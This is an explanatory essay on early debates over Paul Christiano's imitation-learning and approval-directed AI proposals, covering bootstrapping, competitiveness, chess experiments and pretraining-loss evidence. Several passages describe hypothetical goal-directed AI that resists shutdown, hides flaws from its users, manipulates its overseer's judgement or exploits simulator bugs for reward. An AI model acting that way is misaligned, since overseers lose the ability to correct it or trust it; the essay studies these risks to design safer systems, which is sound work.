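# Early objections to safe AI by imitation and approval, 2015–2018, and what became of them

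## What were the imitation and approval proposals, and what did they have to achieve?

Imitation learners and approval-directed agents are two designs for artificial intelligence that are meant to work without a goal. An imitation learner does what a particular person would do in its place. An approval-directed agent takes the action that a person would rate highest after thinking it over. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), developed both ideas in blog posts from 2014 onwards. He hoped developers could use them to build very capable AI that would not turn against its users. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey questioned whether this would work, and Christiano raised several of the objections himself. Most of the argument was about whether a single system could be both safe and as capable as the AI that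 less careful developers would build.

### Why goals were the worry

In 2014 most people who wrote about the long-term risks of AI had in mind a goal-directed agent, a system that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to produce. There were commercial reasons to expect such systems, since they make automation faster and cheaper and let people delegate decisions as well as tasks. Christiano acknowledged this at the start of his first post on the subject, which survives as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles and debate.

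The worry was what would happen when such a machine was cleverer than the people who set its goal. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It starts by observing that human intelligence let people invent tools and strategies for controlling their surroundings. A system smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field could probably invent its own. Almost any long-term goal gives an agent a use for more power and resources, which *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats as a consequence of having goals at all. An agent that wants X also has a reason to go on wanting X, because if it stopped there would be less X. So an agent with a slightly wrong goal might never correct the mistake, and Christiano thought it would have a motive to hide the problem from its users.

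Most researchers who took this seriously looked for better goals, or for a theory of rational agents good enough to help them work out what those goals should be, while Christiano asked whether the AI needed a goal at all.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's 2014 post describes an AI agent, Arthur, and a human, Hugh, whom Christiano called the overseer. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

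About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he compared the rule with goal-direction. A goal-directed agent has a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and picks the action whose expected outcome scores highest. An approval-directed agent has a function V(a), which measures how good the overseer would consider action a upon reflection, and picks the action that maximizes V(a).

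A sensible Hugh rates actions by what he expects them to lead to, so Arthur differs from a goal-directed agent in relying on Hugh's foresight instead of his own. Suppose Arthur is playing chess and can see that giving up his queen wins in twenty moves. If Hugh would still think the sacrifice a blunder after long study, Arthur does not play it, because he chooses moves by Hugh's judgment. This limits his chess to what the weaker of the two players would allow, but it also prevents him from carrying out a brilliant plan that Hugh would reject. Similarly, suppose Hugh tells Arthur to switch off, and Arthur calculates that he could serve Hugh better by staying on. A goal-directed agent with that belief has a reason to stay on, but Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate shutting down above the alternatives.

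Christiano argued that an assistant whose choices have to look good to Hugh could still be useful to him, because the ratings are hypothetical. Arthur predicts how Hugh would score its actions, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can have far more time than the real one, along with computers, assistants and hindsight. The imagined Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions. A chess-playing Arthur might predict which line of play Hugh would want explored next, instead of which final move he would pick. Billions of these small decisions, each as good as long thought could make it, could add up to a player much stronger than Hugh. Arthur might also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, a step known as bootstrapping.

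Christiano thought approval would be easier to define than a good goal. Scoring outcomes "upon reflection" means saying what would count as a good future over billions of years, and that takes a wiser judge than anyone now alive. An overseer who scores an action needs to know only what the AI knows. Christiano gave the example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer can judge the AI's choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to hold it given the AI's evidence and time to think. Christiano said one of the key open questions was whether a human can keep up with everything a capable AI knows.

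The overseer's ratings also have to discourage dangerous risks. Christiano imagined Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 to needless caution and keeps 0 for driving into the river, staying put has a slightly higher expected rating and Arthur waits. Christiano advised making ratings reflect how bad the possible outcomes are, and marking down any action that was risky given what Arthur knew at the time.

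Christiano said he did not know what the code would look like. In the easy case, the programmer has a system that can assign probabilities to ordinary sentences. For each action, the program uses that system to estimate what score between 0 and 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In the hardest case he considered, the system has only a list of ratings that Hugh has actually entered and must predict the rest. In 2014 Christiano would not have used that version where the stakes were high. By the time of the follow-up, he preferred learning from human judgements, because it turned a speculative scheme into something developers could build with existing methods.

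### One request, four designs

Christiano soon began to treat approval-direction as one member of a family. In a post that Arbital preserves, he proposed the name "act-based agents", crediting it to Yudkowsky, for three kinds of system. Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of, imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners take the action the user would prefer them to take. What they share is a focus on the user's short-term preferences about the next step, with no attempt to work out what the user wants from the world as a whole. (The definition of imitation here is a loose one. Most of the later argument concerned systems that copy what a person would do in the AI's place, and that is the sense that matters for the objections.)

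To compare the imitation and approval proposals, suppose the owner of a small taxi firm gives an order taken from an exchange on Arbital, "paint all the cars pink".

- A goal-directed agent scores outcomes by how many cars end up pink. "All the cars" may take in the customers' cars and the neighbours', and an order to stop halfway is an obstacle, because stopping leaves cars unpainted. The designer can add conditions (only these cars, only this much money, stop when told), but then has to think of every condition that matters.
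- An approval-directed agent treats the sentence as evidence about which steps the owner would approve of. He would rate ordering the paint highly and spraying a customer's car very badly. Getting all the cars painted is one of the things he would weigh, along with cost, mess and the law. If he says stop, he would presumably rate stopping above carrying on.
- An imitation learner does what its human model would do with the same order. If the model is a careful painter, the system masks the windows and asks whether the van counts as a car. It also takes that painter's shortcuts, and it does not hit on a method that would never have occurred to the painter.
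- A narrow value learner works out what the owner wants for now (his own cars, pink, by Friday, with clean windows) and acts on that. It parts company with the approval-directed agent when the owner would misjudge. He may approve of a cheap paint because he does not know that it peels, and a narrow value learner with better information would buy the other one.

An agent built on any of the three act-based designs would have no reason to touch the neighbours' cars, as long as its model of the owner was roughly accurate. The two sides disagreed about, among other things, how inaccurate that model could be before something terrible happened.

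### How such systems learn

Two kinds of machine learning matter to the dispute. In supervised learning, developers show a model many inputs paired with the right answers and adjust it until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. But the reward may not capture what the developers meant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for example, mentions agents that exploited bugs in the simulators they were trained in.

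Imitation fits naturally with supervised learning. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that it was already the usual way of training AI systems, though few people described it that way. Systems that recognise objects copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy translators. The exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which pursue an objective defined from outside. He added that the difficulty with scaling up imitation is more that it may stop working than that it becomes dangerous, and that if it stops working, developers will replace it or add to it.

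Developers can use approval in two ways. They can collect an overseer's ratings, train a model to predict them, and have the agent take the action with the highest predicted rating, or they can use the ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky thought the difference between copying a person and seeking that person's approval was very important. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he wrote that an exact imitation of a trustworthy human would be just as trustworthy, but that nobody can say the same of a reinforcement learner that maximises a signal of the human's approval.

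Exact imitation is an ideal, so the argument needs some way of saying how far a copy is from the original. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the person takes action x with probability P(x) and the copy takes it with probability Q(x), the divergence of Q from P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all the actions. It is zero when the two agree everywhere, and its value depends on the order in which P and Q appear. Take a painter who would never spray a neighbour's car, and a copy that does so once in a thousand jobs. D(P‖Q) is then about 0.0014 bits, which is close to nothing, while D(Q‖P) is infinite. Supervised learning ordinarily minimises the first quantity. It punishes a copy heavily for leaving out things the person does, and only lightly for rare additions of its own.

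### Safe and competitive

Christiano's schemes had to meet two requirements. The first was safety in the fairly narrow sense that the system must not work against its overseer. An AI that orders the wrong shade of pink has made a mistake, but it is unsafe only if it does something like hide the order so that its owner can't cancel it. The narrow sense is the useful one here because every system makes some mistakes, and people can usually correct them if the AI isn't trying to prevent it.

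The second requirement was that the scheme be competitive, meaning that it would give a developer a system about as capable and as cheap as the best that anyone could build without regard for safety. In the 2018 exchange on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky, a critic of the proposal, asked for a scheme that ran perhaps 20 times slower than its rivals, not a million times slower. Christiano, who had made the proposal, set a stricter standard. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was out of the question and thought that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". The scheme also had to be ready in time, because a safe design that arrives years after the dangerous one is too late to replace it.

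A scheme that fails on safety is worse than useless, because its users will trust it. A scheme must also be competitive. Safe AI is easy to build if capability does not matter, but if safe designs are much slower or weaker, other developers will build riskier ones, and the most powerful systems will belong to whoever accepted the most risk. An agreement among all developers to hold back would relax this requirement, though the bigger the handicap, the harder such an agreement is to keep.

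The two requirements are in tension for act-based agents. Christiano wrote that all of these systems "only have as much foresight as the user", which he called both a fundamental drawback and, in some sense, the reason they are robust. He hoped the gap between user and AI could stay manageable, since users can get help from other AI systems and only need to be close to the AI in ability. For example, a person might take a few days to check a decision the machine makes in seconds. In nearly every later objection, critics doubted either that users could stay that close or that the methods for keeping them close would preserve safety.

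### Who argued, and when

Christiano was a doctoral student when he began this work. He finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and later moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Three of the critics, Yudkowsky, Taylor and Carey, were at MIRI. In August 2016 MIRI described Taylor as the leader of its new programme on aligning advanced machine learning systems and announced Carey's appointment as an assistant research fellow (MIRI, 2016). Dai, an independent researcher known for work in cryptography and decision theory, made his arguments mostly in comment threads.

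Christiano's post on approval-directed agents came first, in 2014. It ended with three of his own "big concerns": whether such an agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one unless the overseer was extremely powerful, whether anyone could define approval through examples alone, and whether an intelligent agent of this kind could avoid goal-directed behaviour internally. He thought the last concern was the most important. He also doubted that developers could find an approval-directed agent by blind search, which tests many candidate systems and keeps whichever scores best. He wrote that a system that earned approval in every test might not seek it elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximise their number of offspring, though evolution selected them for it. He later added a note withdrawing that conclusion. He now believed that such a search, or the gradient-based training behind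 modern neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents, and he made that case his main priority.

The blog posts and Arbital discussions of 2015 and 2016 widened the subject to imitation and to act-based agents in general. Arbital's copies can be later than the original posts, so the date on its copy of *How common is imitation?*, 4 February 2016, shows only that Christiano had written the post by then. *Abstract approval-direction* has no date on Arbital, but it refers to a year of discussion since the first post. In it, Christiano listed further problems with training on human judgements. The system might come to propose actions that distort the overseer's judgement merely by being shown to him, and the careful reflection that the theory assumes would in practice be limited to perhaps a week of a person's time. In a signed exchange beneath the act-based post, Carey and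 Christiano also argued about errors.

Notes from a conversation about act-based and goal-directed systems appeared in February 2016. In the thread below, Taylor and Christiano debated whether anyone could safely build a good predictor of human planning without first understanding planning.

The longest single critique is Yudkowsky's, written up on 16 March 2018. MIRI published it with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. By then the proposal had grown into iterated amplification, a plan for combining many copies of a weak but trustworthy agent into a stronger one. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a misunderstanding of the plan, and said he could find no single consistent version of it that worked. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. He did not see why Yudkowsky expected them to be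 about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he thought most of them would also apply to any alternative. Yudkowsky advised funders to give Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use.

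## Does an AI that copies a human stop at human level?

An AI that imitates a person seems limited to what that person can do, while an AI trained on results can keep improving after it passes the best people. If imitation does have this limit, it stops being competitive at about the time the risks from other AI become serious.

Christiano raised this objection to his own ideas, first as a point about skill. In *Against mimicry*, one of his posts copied to Arbital, he pointed out that the person being imitated may be bad at the task. Robotic control systems could already do things that a person steering the robot by hand would find very difficult, and he expected the gap to widen.

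The objection also applies to approval-directed agents, because he had acknowledged that all act-based agents have limited foresight. He thought users could get help from other AI systems and could also leave the judging to people they trusted, such as engineers at Google. His post on act-based agents on Arbital explains that the arrangement only had to last until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then, and that he saw little case for planning beyond that.

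In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano acknowledged that the hard part of apprenticeship learning, which is imitation of an expert's demonstrations, is getting the best possible performance. He called this "already a key problem", whereas the hard part of most other approaches to safe AI is keeping the system's behaviour as intended while it grows more capable. He considered letting the AI work out the expert's goals and pursue them in its own way, which would raise the limit on performance, but he did not trust that inference to choose behaviour very unlike the expert's. He therefore kept the strict condition that a person must be able to do a task in substantially the same way before the AI can do it.

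### Copying a person who has help

Christiano's answer was to change whom the AI copies. The AI imitates a person who has AI assistants, and developers train those assistants by the same method. Write H for the person and Aₙ for the AI that comes out of round n. The next AI is then

Aₙ₊₁ = a copy of (H working with Aₙ).

If H with Aₙ does better than Aₙ alone, and the copying loses less than that gain, the next AI is better than the last. Even if the person is no more skilled in round ten than in round one, the combination being copied has improved because the person is working with a better AI.

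*Against mimicry* sketches this for robots: one AI performs basic motions, and a person uses it to produce the training data for another AI that strings the motions together. Suppose a warehouse wants a robot arm to pack fragile orders. A person moving each joint with a joystick takes ten minutes over a box and breaks something in one box out of five, so a straight copy of that person is worthless. One round of bootstrapping might go like this:

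1. The person demonstrates single motions, such as closing the gripper around a mug. Each is manageable if he takes his time. Developers train a first AI to copy them.
2. The person packs boxes again, this time by giving orders ("mug, upright, left corner") that the first AI carries out. He can now think about the packing instead of the joints. A box takes him two minutes and he rarely breaks anything.
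3. Developers record what the cameras showed and which orders he gave, and train a second AI to give the same orders in the same situations.
4. The second AI, using the first to move the arm, packs a box in two minutes with nobody at the controls.

The finished system packs far better than the unaided person, though each of its parts only copies something he did. In the next round he might run twenty arms at once and concentrate on how to load the van, and a third AI would copy that. Christiano saw no need for separate rounds and suggested that it might be more efficient to give the expert the current version of the AI at all times and train it continuously.

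All this depends on several assumptions. The task has to break into pieces that a person can demonstrate, and those pieces may include jobs nobody set out to automate. A chess player might want assistants that evaluate moves or pick out the key considerations in a position, and would then have to demonstrate those jobs too. The copies also have to be good enough at single steps, which is hard to check. A program that compares human and machine play may be unable to tell a good move from a bad one, even if it can easily tell a winning game from a losing one. The person needs time to consult the assistants, so Christiano suggested setting aside real-time tasks, which would rule out much of robotics as an early test. Finally, the scheme has to remain safe over many rounds, a disputed point that a later section covers.

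The most important assumption for competitiveness is that the person contributes something. Suppose the chess player trains an assistant to evaluate moves by looking at the position each move leads to and copying down the current assistant's estimate of it. That is roughly Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with what Christiano called "a gratuitous human in the loop", who adds only cost. Bootstrapping is worth doing only if the person improves on the mechanical rule enough to justify the cost of his time, or if developers find a way to use very little of it.

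### Speed, numbers and pooled knowledge

A copy can also outdo the person without any bootstrapping. It can run faster or in larger numbers, pool what many people know, make fewer random mistakes, or learn things that none of those people knew. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Speed and numbers are the least controversial ways for a copy to exceed human level. A copy that works a hundred times as fast as the person it imitates does a thousand years of work in ten, and a developer can run many copies side by side. This is already superhuman for jobs that mostly take time, such as checking a million lines of code, but it helps less with a problem that the person would never solve. Very long runs also have no human example to imitate, because no one has ever spent a thousand years thinking about a problem.

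Pooling is easy to misunderstand, because a model trained on many people's work does not automatically end up with the best of each. Suppose k experts are equally likely to answer any question x, and expert i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A perfect predictor of the whole group gives that answer with the average probability,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the simple objection holds for a model that copies a group of experts exactly, giving each answer as often as they do. The model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot exceed the best expert's score.

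But developers can change how the copy chooses its answers by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how closely its choices follow its predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as it predicts a person would, and near 0 it nearly always gives the most likely answer.

For example, suppose a lawyer, a doctor and a chemist answer questions divided equally among their fields, each with ten possible answers. Each expert is always right in their own field and guesses at random elsewhere, so each scores 40% overall. A model that copies the mixture of their answers gives the right answer to a legal question with probability (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, which is also 40%, but gives each wrong answer with a probability of only about 7%. At a low enough temperature, the model picks the right answer every time, in all three fields. Zhang and colleagues proved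 a general version of this result for experts who are good at different things.

### What chess showed about random errors

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. Suppose 35% of players find the best move in some position and the other 65% split among twenty worse ones. A literal copy chooses a worse move 65% of the time, while a low-temperature copy finds the best move every time, because more players choose it than any other move. This amounts to a vote among the people in the data. It fails where most people make the same mistake, since the model then makes that mistake every time.

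Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024, with models that are tiny by present standards. They took about a billion games that people had played on the chess site Lichess between January and October 2023, and trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were not given a board, the rules or a reward for winning. The researchers then played each one against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, for 300 games in all. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

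With the temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. The 1000 model surpassed its strongest players by roughly 450 points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

That failure fits the explanation. A player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes a lot of random errors, and a vote removes the errors. The researchers suspected that a 1500 player is not simply a 2000 player who makes random errors. When they measured how varied people's moves were in common positions, the 1500 group's games had the least variety, which left less for a vote to correct. They also found that the improvement came from a few positions, as one would expect if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders. Lowering the temperature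 raised the 1000 model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

The simple form of the objection is false, because an AI trained purely to imitate can beat everyone it imitated. The gain is limited, though, because good moves must already be more common among the people it imitates than any particular bad move. Zhang and colleagues wrote that removing errors offers no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of a human expert. An AI that only removed errors would be very reliable, but to keep up with AI trained on results, it would also have to discover new solutions.

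### Can a copy keep learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that imitating people cannot give a fixed model their ability to discover things by learning. He meant learning on the scale of a career, or of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Over the course of a million games, AlphaZero changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and each improvement builds on earlier ones.

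Byrnes asked what would happen if developers trained a transformer to imitate a learner like that. They would give it the complete record of another program learning an Atari game, from random play to real skill, then freeze its weights and have it continue from where the record stops. Byrnes expected it to play about as well as the program had by the end of the record, but not to keep improving as that program would. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights using only its own temporary calculations. Byrnes thought a real transformer could not do this, although an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could, by checking every possible program and identifying the one that produced the record. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which means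 running the learner itself instead of imitating it.

Byrnes applied this to people as well. A language model might imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory topic that the model already knows from its training data. He did not think it could imitate Joe spending years building a field that does not exist yet.

In his thought experiment, Byrnes imagined training a language model on text stripped of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and of everything that depends on it. He would then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text it can draw on while answering, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicted that the model would fail, though he noted that nobody had tried the experiment.

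Byrnes based his argument on how a transformer works. It passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. It can keep intermediate results from earlier words, but what it works out in a late layer can reach the early layers for the next word only through the word it has written. Suppose it is given textbooks on linear algebra, where understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A student reading the same books would change her brain as she went, and after a few weeks she would easily understand a sentence that had meant nothing to her. The model has to get from matrices to eigenvectors within its few layers every time it writes a word. Byrnes thought notes would not help, because the model could not follow them any better than the textbooks.

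His critics replied that written reasoning gets around the limit on layers. The model can write down a conclusion in a form that its early layers can use straight away, and then build on it. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit it, to make several attempts, and to notice when one has failed. The critic who pressed this hardest agreed that current models were bad at it, and was unsure whether predicting text would ever produce the skill. He also doubted that an AI would need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra from scratch to automate AI research, since it already knows so much from training.

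Another reply was that developers could periodically retrain a model on its own reasoning. Byrnes accepted that this would count as continual learning, because the weights change. He doubted that it would let a closed group of language models invent useful new concepts, and in any case the learning would come from the retraining rather than from imitating a learner.

An experiment needing fairly few resources could provide evidence on this. Researchers can train a transformer on the early part of another program's learning record, stop well before that program reaches its best play, and see whether the transformer goes on to outperform anything in the record. Some researchers have reported that transformers can pick up learning methods from such records. Byrnes objected that the papers he had read did not separate learning how to learn from learning what the teacher eventually learned.

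In practice, developers have mostly worked on memory. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this could be enough to be useful. A model can keep notes and read them in later sessions, and newer models do this better. One model, Kimi K2.5, still tends to bring up a note from the start of its context even when the note is irrelevant. The article nevertheless predicts that such notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Byrnes could accept all of this, since his claim is about new understanding, not stored facts.

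His argument is a weaker objection to Christiano's plan than it might seem, because in bootstrapping a real person stays involved and keeps learning, and developers train a new copy in every round. If the person spends a year working out a new method with his assistants, the next AI can copy someone who knows it. The argument would be a serious objection if developers replaced the person with a frozen copy and expected the copies to keep inventing for decades.

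### How much comes from prediction

Developers first train today's leading language models to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. This stage, called pretraining, is a form of imitation. A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The resulting models now prove theorems that no person had proved. Whether that counts in favour of imitation depends on how much each stage contributes to this ability.

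The usual measure of the first stage is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average of −log Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If P is the true distribution of the text, this average equals

H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove, and D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence described in the previous section. H(P) is constant for a fixed set of text, so when the loss falls, D(P‖Q) falls and the model becomes a closer copy.

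In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

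Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. The timing fits this view, since the mathematics arrived as prediction was improving fastest. But the loss of 0.76 is for a model before reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much of the mathematics was due to the later training.

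Earlier models give a clearer comparison, because several of them had nearly the same loss and very different abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which is where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists these figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on an Anthropic index:

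| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than the other three models, and it scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3, which had learned to work through problems at length before answering, predicted text about as well as GPT-4o but scored 22 points more. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

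Other evidence from those years supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that the company's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. He also reported a concern that the sudden change in the graph is a measurement artefact. He doubted this but could not rule it out, because OpenAI has said that its test set is small. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

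The most direct estimate of the split comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026). He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well the model underneath each one predicted text written after its training ended. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a general index of ability from that measurement and the release date. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about 52% of the pace of improvement remained when prediction quality was held fixed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether he tested the models on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the complaint that OpenAI's graph depends on its choice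 of code.

The remaining half reflects more than reinforcement learning, because release date is a proxy for everything else that changed, including how much computing a model uses while answering. Ivanov also did not know whether the figure applies to the strongest models, whose weights are private. The two stages depend on each other, so no percentage can fully separate them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works among the things a model already tries, and a model that predicts mathematics poorly will rarely try anything that works. Prediction quality is also an imperfect measure of ability. Ivanov noted that a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but can still be arbitrarily capable.

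The theorems do not settle the argument with Byrnes. A proof can be new because it combines known ideas in a way nobody had tried, and he never denied that language models can do that. A model that invented a concept and then built a field on it, all with its weights fixed, would count against him. He also pointed out that some theorem-proving AI systems rely on a proof checker to verify their work, whereas people made progress in mathematics for centuries without one.

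Christiano acknowledged that copying a person "feels gratuitous" where a task comes with clear feedback from outside. He wanted to study imitation on such tasks anyway, because he suspected that training on those rewards would be hard to scale safely, and because he expected more and more tasks to have no clear reward. At present, a developer who relied on imitation alone would give up a large share of each year's progress, perhaps half if Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading models. Commercial pressure therefore favours training on rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite the alignment problems that come with it.

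## What is lost when the copy is not exact?

The main attraction of an AI that copies its user is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano put it in *Against mimicry*, an Arbital post in which he called such an AI a copycat. A user who would never scheme to take over the world can be confident, without a theory of values, that his copycat won't either. But Christiano abandoned this guarantee in the same post because it holds only for a perfect copy, and he did not expect realistic systems to copy people perfectly at anything complicated.

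He first had to define copying when the person and the machine are so different. He imagined the user operating the AI by remote control, so that the user's commands have the same format as the AI's own. The AI then predicts which command the user would send, given what its sensors show. This defines what the AI should try to do, but the AI may be unable to do it.

### The robot that stacks slowly

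Christiano imagined a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person succeeds in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can stack them too, but needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

Christiano wrote that, by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. One measure is the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing in a given trial. A robot that always fails matches the person 5% of the time, while one that stacks slowly never does, because the person never takes 10 seconds. Another measure is how hard it is to tell them apart. A judge who watches one trial, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can always tell which it was if the robot stacks slowly, but will be wrong 2.5% of the time if the robot always fails.

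Christiano also claimed that constant failure minimises the KL divergence. This is true if the robot's distribution comes first. A robot that always fails then has a divergence of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person's probability of doing that is zero. If the human's distribution comes first, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because it includes the term 0.95 × ln(0.95/0).

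| Robot's policy | Chance of matching the human | D(robot‖human) | D(human‖robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 5% | about 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Always stack slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite |

So Christiano's claim is right for D(robot‖human). Supervised learning ordinarily minimises D(human‖robot), and by that measure all of the robot's policies are equally bad, so minimising it does not favour failing.

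But his conclusion holds again if the robot has even a small chance of a fast stack. If it manages one in 1% of trials, D(human‖robot) is about 4.18 nats when the robot fails in all the other trials and about 4.21 when it stacks slowly in half of them, so failing is still the slightly better imitation.

The user wants the robot to stack the blocks successfully and slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concluded that developers have no guarantee that an imitator will avoid what its user wouldn't do, and that they shouldn't want such a guarantee. They could fix this example by ignoring time and comparing only the finished piles. A robot that stacked slowly 95% of the time would then be a perfect copy. But someone would have to decide which differences matter, and avoiding that decision was part of the appeal of imitation.

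Christiano's fallback was to have the AI maximize something. It could work out what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or choose actions that a rater would score highly as reproductions of the intended behaviour. He thought this was sensible and the only response that anyone really understood. He still wanted to fix direct imitation, because he hoped to avoid some of the problems that come with maximizing anything.

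Michael Cohen, who works on the theory of safe AI, was not convinced by the example. In a 2019 discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, he asked why a good approximation to the best possible sequence predictor would not be enough. Such a predictor estimates what comes next from everything that has happened so far, and improves with evidence. Cohen accepted that it could fail like the robot if it had too few examples or was a bad approximation. Otherwise, he thought, it would learn as much of the person's behavior as it could. He saw the complaint that people really want the blocks stacked as a wish for more capable safe AI, which would be better if anyone knew how to build it.

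This reply works better for text than for robots. Cohen's own proposal was to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them things, and train an AI to predict what they type. Such an AI can type anything the people can. But a robot whose arm is slower than a person's can't match the person's movements, even if it predicts them perfectly.

But a text model can run into a similar limit in its reasoning. Suppose a mathematician usually answers questions with a correct three-line proof, and the model can find only three-page proofs. Its closest imitation may be three lines that look like a proof but are wrong, even though it could have written a correct longer one. Cohen would call this a bad approximation, but every real predictor is an approximation, so the kind of mistakes it makes matters a great deal.

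### Meeting halfway

Christiano tried to repair this by changing what the human does. His proposal, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, was for AI systems that are very strong in some ways and weaker than people in others. He thought approval-direction suited weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suited systems powerful enough to copy a person. A system between these extremes might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

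The proposal is a game with three players, who repeat it until they have adjusted to one another:

- Hugh, the human, always performs the task. Among the ways of performing it, he looks for one that will make Eva think he is Arthur.
- Arthur, the AI in training, knows nothing about the task. He tries to make Eva think he is Hugh.
- Eva, a second AI, looks at what they produce and guesses who produced it.

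In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon notice that only Hugh finishes in 3 seconds. Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds to fool her, and then Arthur could match him by stacking slowly. Arthur would have no reason to fail on purpose, because Hugh now never fails.

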